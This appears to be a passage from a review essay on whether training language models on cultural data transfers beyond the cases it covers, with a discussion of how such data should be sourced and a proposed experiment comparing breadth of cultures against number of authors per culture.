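Qi and colleagues suggest that cultural differences survive because models represent cultural questions differently from other questions. A simple classifier could tell the two types apart from the models' internal representations, but it could also do so from the questions' wording alone, so this is weak evidence that the models distinguish questions whose answers depend on culture. The differences may instead have survived because the training had little effect on questions unlike those it used. It made Qwen2.5 about 15 points more consistent on questions similar to its training questions, but only two to five points on questions whose answers differ between cultures. A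 method with broader effects might erase some of those differences.

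## Does training on cultural material help beyond the cases it covers?

Training on material about one culture can raise a model's scores on questions about others, but much of the gain seems to come from learning how to answer the questions. In an experiment on Arab countries, examples from Indonesia and the United States helped about as much as Arab ones. Training on survey answers moved models closer to a country's average opinion but didn't improve how they represented differences of opinion within that country.

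### Three levels of transfer

A model that has memorised its training material can answer any question the material covers, so only new cases show whether it has learned more than that. Suppose that developers train a model on Egyptian wedding customs. They can then test it on:

- new questions about the same culture, such as Egyptian funerals;
- a related culture, such as weddings in Jordan;
- an unrelated culture, such as weddings in Japan.

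A gain on a more distant culture isn't necessarily more impressive. Facts about Egypt are of little use for questions about Japan, so if training on Egyptian material improves a model's answers about Japan, the gain must come from something more general. The model may have learned a useful habit, such as checking whether the local custom differs from the American one, or it may just have learned the format of the test.

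The pattern of gains across countries is therefore more informative than any single score. If the model has learned about Egypt, its scores should rise most for Egypt, less for Jordan and hardly at all for Japan, where they might even fall if the model applies Egyptian customs. Similar gains everywhere suggest a general skill or familiarity with the format. The CultureLens models, for instance, learned to resist false norms about as well in new countries as in familiar ones.

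### Fifty survey questions

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) reports gains from fine-tuning on very little cultural data. The researchers took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, had GPT-4 reword them, and paired each version with the average answer from one culture. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on this data cost about six dollars per culture. Across nine cultures, the fine-tuned models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 and about as high as GPT-4.

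In nearly all the tests, the models classified texts, for example as offensive language, hate speech or spam. People in different cultures disagree about what is offensive, but it is hard to see how the average Turkish opinion on family or politics would help a model recognise Turkish spam. Scores on most tasks rose as the researchers added up to 500 reworded examples, but all of them fell at 1,000. A single model trained on all nine cultures beat GPT-3.5 by only a little over 4%. Li and colleagues attribute the small margin to interference between the cultures' data.

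Later work casts doubt on whether such training teaches a model about a particular culture. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, applied the method to three newer models and made a separate version of each for ten cultures. They then tested every version on every culture's texts, asking whether a text was offensive. If the Korean version had learned something specific to Korea, it should have done better on Korean texts than the Greek or Turkish version. To measure this, they calculated for each culture

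*score of the culture's own version ÷ best score of any version*

and averaged the results into a distinctiveness score. Llama scored 0.76 after training on survey answers, so versions trained on other cultures often did considerably better than the culture's own.

Adilazuarda and colleagues also tried adding Wikipedia articles about each culture and short scenes of everyday etiquette from *NormAd*. The table shows the distinctiveness scores.

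| Training material | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey answers and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey answers and scenes | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Only the scenes improved distinctiveness in all three models, although according to the paper's abstract the added texts "consistently improve" it. Wikipedia lowered it in two, and combining all three sources never raised it. The scenes may have worked better because they describe what people do in particular situations, whereas an encyclopedia summarises a culture's history and traditions. Even so, the scenes clearly improved detection of offensive texts only in Llama.

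Another problem is that the distinctiveness score would be a perfect 1 if all ten versions were identical, since each would tie for the best score on every culture. Qwen's high scores might therefore mean that training hardly changed it. Comparing each culture's own version with the average of the other nine would avoid this.

Some of the benefit of survey training had nothing to do with culture. In the base version of Llama, the training reduced the share of unusable answers, such as nonsense or replies that ignored the instructions, from 20% to 15%, and the overall score rose. In the version already trained to follow instructions, the share fell from 21% to 11%, but the overall score dropped slightly.

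Averages also leave out variation within a country. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the *CultureLLM* method with six newer models and tested them on four survey questions absent from the training material, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. After training on Mexican answers, the models' answers for Mexico moved closer to the centre of Mexican opinion, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their score for representing groups within Mexico, such as older women with little schooling, fell by 0.010.

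This second score is the cube root of

*accuracy × amount of variation × structure*

where accuracy is how close the answers are for each group, the amount of variation is whether the groups differ as much as they do in the survey, and structure is whether the right groups differ. A model that gives every group the same answer scores zero, however close that answer is to the national average. The *CultureLLM* method can hardly improve this score, because its training material contains only one answer per question for the whole country.

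### A simulated form of contact

In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) tried to produce more varied training material by simulating conversations between people from different cultures. GPT-3.5 played both an English-speaking woman called Lily and someone from another culture, such as an Arab man called Abdul. The two discussed survey questions, such as whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life, and the researchers turned the conversations into 41,000 training examples.

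Models fine-tuned on these examples beat GPT-4 at detecting harmful or unwanted content in five of eight cultures. The researchers also had 24 people learn about a culture by chatting with a model. Those who used the fine-tuned models scored higher on a test of the culture's values than those who used GPT-4, but only two people used each model for each culture.

For Arab culture, the researchers compared different kinds of conversation and found that those between a man and a woman from different cultures made the best training material. Li and colleagues refer to theories that disagreement and discussion lead people to think more deeply. But since one model played both parts, neither character could tell the other anything the model hadn't already learned. The main outside information was the survey answer in the prompt, and without it Abdul expressed opinions that contradicted those of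 Arab respondents. More likely, these conversations worked best because they stated the same information in more varied ways, which also helped the models that learned from invented biographies.

More recent methods use other kinds of machine-written text. *C-Mining* (2026) reports that training on 50,000 such examples led to higher scores than *CultureLLM* on four tests of cultural knowledge and reasoning. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026), however, argues that most machine-written material imitates general cultural knowledge, which does not fully prepare a model to apply that knowledge to a task.

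### Twelve examples from one Arab country

Arab countries are well suited to testing transfer between related cultures because they share a written language and much of their history but differ in their customs. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) used about 3,200 questions on everyday life in 13 of these countries, each with one right and two wrong answers. They gave four models 12 examples from a single country, then tested the models on all 13 countries. They either put the examples in the prompt or trained the model further on them to prefer the human-written answers to its own.

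Accuracy rose by about 2 to 5 percentage points on average, depending on which country supplied the examples, but results varied widely between models. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 gained about 18 points with either method. SILMA, a model built for Arabic, gained about one point at most, and ALLaM, another Arabic model, lost 15 points when the examples were in the prompt.

When the 12 examples covered different topics, the largest gain was 34 points, for Gemma 2 trained on examples from Jordan. Examples about food alone raised Gemma's score more, by up to 38 points with Egyptian ones. Before training, Gemma had answered 34.6% of the questions correctly, barely more than the 33.3% expected from guessing. Twelve facts about Jordan can't teach a model the answers to two-thirds of the questions about 13 countries, so Gemma must already have had much of the relevant knowledge but been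 unable to show it in this format.

Almheiri and colleagues also tried examples from outside the region. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions about Arab countries that two of the models answered correctly.

| Source of the 12 examples | Qwen2.5, prompt | Qwen2.5, training | ALLaM, prompt | ALLaM, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 52 | 52 | 70 | 70 |
| Arab countries (average) | 69 | 69 | 55 | 70 |
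| Aceh, Indonesia | 69 | 67 | 66 | 73 |
| Papua, Indonesia | 71 | 67 | 71 | 72 |
| United States | 69 | 70 | 66 | 73 |

The researchers conclude that cultural common sense transfers beyond the Arab world. They point out that seven of the 12 American examples don't conflict with Arab values. But if American examples work as well as Jordanian ones, the models may have learned only what kind of answer the test requires. Twelve chemistry questions in the same format would be a stricter control. If they helped as much, the gain would not depend on cultural content.

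Other results from the same study also suggest that the format mattered more than the content. When the examples were in the prompt, Qwen gained an average of 17.9 points on the country that supplied them and 17.7 points on the other twelve, so local examples had almost no advantage. Gemma gained an average of 28 points from training when all 12 examples were about food, and 23 points when they covered 12 different topics. Training Qwen on 100 examples instead of 12 increased its gain only from about 18 to 19 points, although the two figures come from slightly different sets of questions.

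Another version of the test, which used the probability a model gave to the correct ending of a sentence, showed a hint of cultural transfer. ALLaM scored 39.9% with Arab examples in the prompt and 37.8 to 38.7% with Indonesian or American ones. Qwen showed a similar difference of about one point. But when the researchers trained ALLaM on the examples, the foreign ones worked better. All four models also started at 32 to 36% on this version, which is close to guessing if they were choosing among three endings.

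If cultural examples mainly teach the format, they should help less when the training doesn't resemble the test. Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They trained four models on 1,000 examples from the same collection of questions about Arab life, but removed the wrong options so that the models practised writing answers instead of choosing them. The models' average accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test about six Arab countries fell by 0.4 points. A second set of cultural examples raised it by 0.3 points.

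As a control, Attia and colleagues trained the same models on 980 questions about Arabic language and grammar. Accuracy on the cultural test rose in all four models, by 2.4 points on average. The researchers suggest that the test depends more on general competence in Arabic than on cultural knowledge. The test has only 180 questions, so the average gain is about four more correct answers per model and could be due to chance. The grammar questions also contain some cultural content, since Arabic speakers wrote them.

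Cultural training didn't reliably help with proverbs or idioms either, although understanding them depends partly on knowing the culture. Training on one of the two cultural datasets lowered both Arabic models' scores on proverbs by three to four points. Training on poems and their explanations raised scores on Egyptian idioms by 2.3 points on average, so models can transfer some of what they learn between kinds of figurative language.

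These models had seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones might transfer more. But the results agree with those of Sahu and colleagues, whose model hardly improved at judging norms after fine-tuning on the cultural part of their data.

### Millions of questions about pictures

Perhaps even a thousand examples are too few. Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) used far more in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*. They took facts about three million people, places, foods and other things from the public database Wikidata and turned them into 22 million questions about pictures, covering 42 countries and 39 languages. A typical question shows a photograph of someone and asks where they were born.

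The researchers trained an existing model, Pangea, on most of these questions and called the result CulturalPangea. Its average score on seven tests rose from 55.3 to 60.3. About 43% of that gain came from one test of identifying people and things, where the score rose by 15.1 points. The average gain on the other six was 3.3 points. On the three tests the researchers classify as cultural understanding, the gains were between 1.6 and 3.6 points.

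Scores on the cultural tests rose steadily as CulturalPangea was trained on more cultural data. But more data also meant longer training, and the mixture included 5.8 million general examples. To isolate the effect of the cultural data, researchers would have to train a second model for just as long on general questions about pictures.

CulturalPangea also improved in 17 languages that were not in its cultural training data, by 3.3 points on average. The largest gains were in Scots Gaelic (11.1 points) and Assamese (10.4 points), whose close relatives, Irish and Bengali, were in the training data. This could be because knowledge transfers best between related cultures, or because the model became better at reading these languages without learning anything about Scotland or Assam. But having a related language in the training data didn't always help much. Danish gained only 2.3 points, even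 though the data included Norwegian.

The gains also depended on the topic. Accuracy rose by 11.5% for questions about heritage and 9.2% for food, but by only 2.1% for religion and 0.7% for festivals. This is probably because Wikidata can include the fact that a building is a temple and its date, but seldom includes how visitors should behave inside. Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that their data covers social norms and implicit values poorly. The project shows that a large amount of cultural data can improve recognition and factual knowledge, but the project provides little evidence about cultural competence.

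### When a little information does harm

In *CultureScope*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures, with zero to three pieces of cultural knowledge in the prompt. The models did worse with a small amount of knowledge than with none. They did better when they had enough, but the amount they needed varied from model to model.

This looks a little like the effect of shallow contact on the Boston commuters, who became less favourable to immigration after merely seeing Spanish speakers on their platform. But the models lost accuracy, which is different from developing worse attitudes.

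A simpler explanation is that any extra text in a prompt can distract a model from the question, and one piece of knowledge may not help enough to make up for this. Alternatively, the model may rely too heavily on the one fact it receives, when some of the questions require several facts about a culture. For example, a question about a Spanish family might depend both on the tradition that women do the housework and on the fact that many women now have careers. A model that sees only the tradition in its prompt may give an outdated answer, even if it would have considered both without that addition. The CultureLens models also gave too much weight to norms in the prompt.

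Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing the cultural fact with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If accuracy fell by the same amount, distraction would be enough to explain the result. If only the cultural fact lowered accuracy, the model would be relying on it too heavily. Either way, the finding is about information in a prompt, so it can't show that training on a little cultural text would do harm.

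### Breadth and amount

No study since mid-2026 seems to vary the number of cultures and the amount of material per culture separately. Existing experiments usually change both at once or only one. CulturalPangea was trained on more cultures, and on more material about each, than its predecessor. The single *CultureLLM* model for nine cultures did worse than nine separate models, but it also had to give different answers to the same questions depending on the culture in the prompt.

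A direct test could compare models trained on three sets: 10 cultures with 1,000 examples each, 100 cultures with 100 examples each, and 10 cultures with 100 examples each. The first set differs from the third only in the number of examples per culture, and the second differs from the third only in the number of cultures. Researchers would then test the models on new questions about the same cultures, related cultures and unrelated ones. They would also need a control model trained on questions in the same format but with no cultural content.

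By the sampling argument from the research on human contact, more examples per culture should help most with new questions about the cultures covered, just as more days with one partner give a better idea of that partner. Adding cultures should help most with those the training leaves out, provided that customs vary in ways a model can learn from other cases. A model trained on more cultures could learn, for instance, that rules about refusing food often depend on who is offering.

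## How should training data be chosen, given this evidence?

Developers who want a model to know more about a culture should collect text from many independent members of that culture and treat translations as a supplement. It is less clear whether a limited budget should go towards more cultures or more material on each.

| Choice | What the evidence favours | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Many authors or few | Many, if they write independently | The sampling argument, and experiments with models that were not about culture |
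| Text by members or translations | Text by members for local knowledge, translations for general knowledge | Experiments with models |
| Pretraining or post-training | Pretraining to add knowledge, post-training to get models to use it | Separate experiments on each stage |
| More cultures or more on each | Depends on the purpose | Mostly analogy with people |

### Ten authors or a thousand

Suppose a developer has room for 10,000 documents about one country and wants a model to learn how strongly people there feel that a guest must bring a gift. The formula from the research on human contact applies with authors in place of partners and documents in place of days. As before, authors' usual views have a variance of 1, and each author's documents have a variance of 1 around that author's usual view.

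| Authors | Documents by each | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0011 |

Another 10,000 documents by the same 10 people would hardly reduce the error and could still miss a minority custom altogether. If 5% of families keep a custom, the chance that none of 10 randomly chosen authors comes from such a family is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 1,000 authors, the chance is practically zero.

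These figures assume that the authors write independently. If they copy from one another or from the same source, they tend to be wrong in the same direction. When the correlation between any two authors' deviations from the group's average is *r*, then *n* authors are worth only

*n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

independent ones. If a thousand travel writers have relied on the same guidebook and *r* is 0.1, they are worth about 9.9 independent authors, and no number of similar writers could be worth more than 10. If a thousand pages are near-copies of one article and *r* is 0.95, they are worth about 1.05 authors. A mistake in the original article would appear a thousand times and look like agreement among a thousand people. Rewording a text can still help a model recall the facts in it, so a developer could first collect independent accounts and then reword them.

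A model in training does not calculate an average in this way, so the formula is only a rough guide. Some experiments with models give similar results. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small models on 100,000 words of speech recorded around 1, 3, 10 or 18 young children. Models trained on recordings from more children were better at predicting new speech from the whole group, with a gain of about 0.36 bits per word from 1 child to 18, but showed no clear improvement in grammar.

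Models trained on one child's recordings predicted words from that child's surroundings better than words from other children's, by 0.77 bits per word. This resembles the difference between knowing one partner well and knowing the group. But about 95% of the advantage came from words missing from the model's training text, so training on more children's recordings may have helped mainly by covering more of the test vocabulary.

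Datasets with few writers can also teach a model those writers' habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that models could recognise the most productive writers of some question sets from their writing, and that models did not always generalise to questions by new writers. One person had written 24% of the questions in one set. If the same few people write both the training examples and the test for a culture, a model may score well only because it has learned how they write questions. Developers can avoid this by testing on questions from people whose work was left out of the training data.

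### More cultures or more on each?

The sampling argument favours new authors from poorly covered cultures. Adding ten independent authors to an existing 10 reduces the squared error by about 0.05, while adding ten to an existing 1,000 reduces it by about 0.00001. A developer of a chatbot for the whole world should therefore get more from ten Tu authors than from ten more French ones. If the chatbot serves only one country, its developer has good reason to concentrate on that country's regions and minorities instead.

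However, a developer with little computing power may do better to cover fewer cultures thoroughly. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained small models on artificial text that mixed facts with varying numbers of sentence patterns. Greater variety improved results only when the models had enough training, and when training was short, an intermediate amount of variety worked best. Sentence patterns are much simpler than cultures, so this too is an analogy.

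The review *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) concludes that more data is necessary but doesn't guarantee that a model will reason appropriately about a local culture. Who wrote the data and when the model learns from it also matter.

### Local text or translated text

Translated text can improve a model's general abilities while leaving it weaker on local knowledge. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) machine-translated about 100 billion tokens of English web text into 36 languages. They compared models trained on the translations with models trained on web pages collected in those languages. On standard tests in five languages, the translation-trained models matched the other models' final score with about 72% less training text, and scored about 15% higher after equal training.

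The English source was of higher quality than the other web pages, so the translation itself may have contributed nothing to this gain. Many standard tests are also translated from English, which favours models trained on translated English text.

On Norwegian idioms and quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster, however, models trained on Norwegian web pages did better than those trained on translated text. They did so throughout training and in both official written standards of Norwegian. This is fairly strong evidence for local text, since the translated text came from a better source. But Idahl and colleagues trained each model only once, and neither test measures conduct.

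*MELLA* (2025) reports a similar contrast for models that describe pictures in languages with little training data. Training on translated material made the descriptions more fluent, but the models still rarely named the culturally specific things in the pictures. Training on descriptions from web pages in the local language made the models several times more accurate at naming them.

Some languages have so little original text that developers can hardly avoid using translations. For Maltese, the translated collection is 182 times as large as the web collection. Translations can help a model learn the language, but developers shouldn't count them as coverage of Maltese culture.

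### Pretraining or post-training

Additional pretraining can teach a model a good deal about a culture. *BertaQA* (2024) tested this with multiple-choice questions in English about Basque and general topics. It compared three sizes of Llama 2, an older model from Meta, with Latxa, the same models after further pretraining on Basque text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after this training. Guessing would give 33%.

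| Model size (parameters) | Basque topics | General topics |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 42 → 48 | 64 → 53 |
| 13 billion | 44 → 57 | 70 → 67 |
| 70 billion | 49 → 63 | 78 → 74 |

The models learned from Basque text but answered questions in English, so much of the knowledge must have transferred between the languages. Yet they did slightly better on Basque topics when the questions were in Basque. The questions are mostly about facts, such as where a dance comes from, so the gains do not show that the models could advise a visitor.

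Fine-tuning is cheaper and can also help. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025) cites many studies in which pretraining or fine-tuning improved cultural knowledge or awareness. There is less research on training with preference ratings, but the paper describes a study by Jinnai in which models learned a community's moral judgements more accurately from ratings by its members.

Post-training seems best suited to getting a model to use what it already knows, so its examples should resemble real requests. A request for help choosing a hat for a Chinese friend is better practice than a quiz question about green hats. Sahu and colleagues asked 81 people where they most needed better cultural awareness from AI, and creative writing, translation and messages ranked highest. The survey is small, but those tasks seem a reasonable place to start.

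### Datasets made with communities

Several projects have asked people from many countries to write or rate examples. They differ in how much the participants could decide, and only one of the four projects below has tested whether its data improved a model.

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long project, run by the AI company Cohere's research lab, in which 2,997 registered contributors in 119 countries produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages. They chose their languages, wrote questions and answers, and edited and rated one another's work. They also argued with the organisers about which dialects counted as separate languages. Contributors to the Telugu dataset made sure to include many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry.

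The contributors were volunteers who wanted to see their languages represented, although the organisers sent gifts to some of them. Relying on volunteers made participation very uneven. The median language had 15 authors, but one person wrote all the Zulu examples and another all the Sindhi ones. In 12 languages, the five most active people wrote everything. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers withdrew when civil war broke out. By the sampling argument, a model can learn a lot about one Zulu speaker from the Zulu examples, but much less about Zulu speakers in general.

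Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, tested whether the data helped. Adding it to a larger mixture improved the model's open-ended answers, as judged by GPT-4. But when they increased its share of the training to 25%, the model trained on each example more than 30 times, and this mixture had the lowest average scores of the three they compared. They suspect the model learned the particular examples too closely. They tested general quality, so the results don't show whether the model learned more about the contributors' cultures.

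*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings instead of written examples. Its 1,500 participants, including representative samples of the British and American populations, chose what to say to various models in 8,011 conversations and scored the replies. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so developers can see who disagrees with whom before they combine the ratings. The main gap is that people who don't speak English could not take part. The project was designed to study whose preferences models should follow, and it did not test whether the ratings improve a model's cultural competence.

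In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues at Google (2025) combined automated collection with community work. They took items such as landmarks and festivals from Wikidata for 29 countries and had a Gemini model suggest more. People in nine of the countries contributed food, clothing and holidays that the other methods had missed, about 200 items per topic. The researchers say they paid the contributors and checkers fairly, but do not give an amount.

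To save money, the researchers had people check only the 30% of Gemini's suggestions that were least popular in web searches. Three people from the relevant country reviewed each of these, and it stayed in the dataset if any of them considered it part of their culture. This rule protects customs known only in some regions, but one person's mistake can let in a false item. The researchers used the data to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mentioned the United States far more than most other countries, but they did not train a model on it.

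*Global PIQA* (2025) gave its question writers the most freedom, letting them choose their own topics and methods. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote questions about everyday life in their own languages, in return for co-authorship. One group spent a month adapting sentences they had heard from family and friends, and another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents. Two groups used language models for first drafts but kept only 15% and 22% of them.

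The final *Global PIQA* test has 100 questions for each of 136 language varieties. The organisers limited near-copies by removing questions that shared too many words with others. The licence forbids training on the questions, so developers can use the test to find gaps but not to fill them directly. They could still use its methods to write training data.

### Objections to more coverage

A model that knows more customs might apply them to people who don't follow them. Miao and colleagues warn that adapting answers to a user's culture can reinforce stereotypes and echo chambers, overlook people with two cultures, and override what the user wanted. Guessing a user's customs is riskier than guessing their units of measurement. If a greeting makes it 80% likely that a user is Indian, and 60% of Indians who use the greeting follow a certain norm, the chance that the user is an Indian who follows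 the norm is only 48%.

This is a reason to be careful with guesses, but not to leave cultural knowledge out of a model's training data. A developer can train a model on Indian customs and also train it to ask which ones the user follows, or to give an answer that works either way. Asking takes the user's time, so it makes most sense when a wrong guess could do harm.

More material can also reinforce a model's stereotypes, particularly if it all describes educated people in the capital. The remedy is to seek authors from different regions, classes and generations, and to keep their disagreements in the data. Google's pipeline assigned one main language to each country, which Stepanyan and colleagues acknowledge is inadequate for India or Nigeria. Fine-tuning on one average answer per country also ignores differences within each country.

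Cultural training can damage other skills. In the Basque results, the smallest model lost 11 points on general topics and gained only six on Basque ones. The largest model lost about four and gained over 13, so the trade-off may be better for large models. Developers could also label the cultural content instead of training on it alone. Sahu and colleagues did this, and their model's performance in mathematics did not fall.

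The hardest objection concerns norms that the developer or some people in the culture reject. In some families, older relatives expect to decide whom a daughter marries. If a model fits its advice to that norm, the advice favours the relatives over a daughter who wants to choose for herself. Training on survey averages or majority ratings makes this more likely, because they give the most weight to the most common view.

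One reply is that the daughter also needs a model that understands the norm. Advice to "just say no" may be useless to her, while an adviser who understands the norm could explain how her relatives are likely to react and whom she might ask for support. A model can understand a norm without endorsing it, but someone still has to decide which answers to reward in post-training.

Developers have published general principles for such decisions. Anthropic says in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that it wants the model to be welcome to people of many traditions and worldviews, and to be wary of making the world less diverse. Where ethical traditions disagree, it wants Claude to emphasise cooperation and fair terms for living together. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the main positions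 on disputed questions.

Both approaches allow for local customs without making the local majority the final authority. They describe what the companies want, so they aren't evidence that the models behave this way. They also don't settle difficult cases. For example, a model can describe every position on family authority fairly and still have to decide what to suggest when the daughter asks what to do.

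### A proposed experiment

This proposal extends the fine-tuning test suggested earlier by also varying the number of authors per culture. Researchers would train four models from scratch, each on the same general text plus 100,000 documents about cultures. Only the origin of those documents would differ. The table shows how many documents each author would contribute.

| | 10 authors per culture | 200 authors per culture |
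|---|---|---|
| 10 cultures | 1,000 | 50 |
| 100 cultures | 100 | 5 |

The researchers would leave 20 further cultures out of all the training text, including the general text. They would then give each model a few facts about one of these cultures and ask it to predict other customs, as a newcomer has to. They would choose customs that differ from the model's usual answer. Sometimes they would ask about a custom directly, and sometimes they would ask for advice without mentioning it. They would also include false claims and customs that the culture's members disagree about.

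A model trained on 100 cultures gets only a tenth as much training data on each as a model trained on 10. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) addressed a similar problem by training one model on twice as many tasks for twice as long, which kept the amount of training per task the same. Here, researchers could train a fifth model on 100 cultures with 10,000 documents on each. The same study removed the training tasks most closely related to the test. Researchers could repeat this experiment without the training cultures closest to the held-out ones, to see whether any gain depends on them.

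The choice of cultures matters as well as their number. *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* (2026) used the same total training budget to compare two collections of ten sources, one of which covered a wider range of types. The equivalent here would be to compare ten neighbouring cultures with ten from different parts of the world. The researchers would train a final control model on 100,000 documents with no cultural content, and would train every model several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

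If the models trained on 100 cultures did better on the new ones, whatever the number of authors, this would favour breadth across cultures. If 200 authors per culture helped and more cultures didn't, this would favour many independent views of a few cultures. If 10 cultures with 10 authors each gave the best result, this would favour depth, since many documents by one person may show how customs fit together in a life. If only the fifth model improved, the others would have been limited by the amount of text on each culture.

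If covering more cultures improved answers to direct questions but not unprompted advice, it would have given the model knowledge but not competence. If no model beat the control, none of these ways of choosing training text would have helped with unfamiliar cultures.
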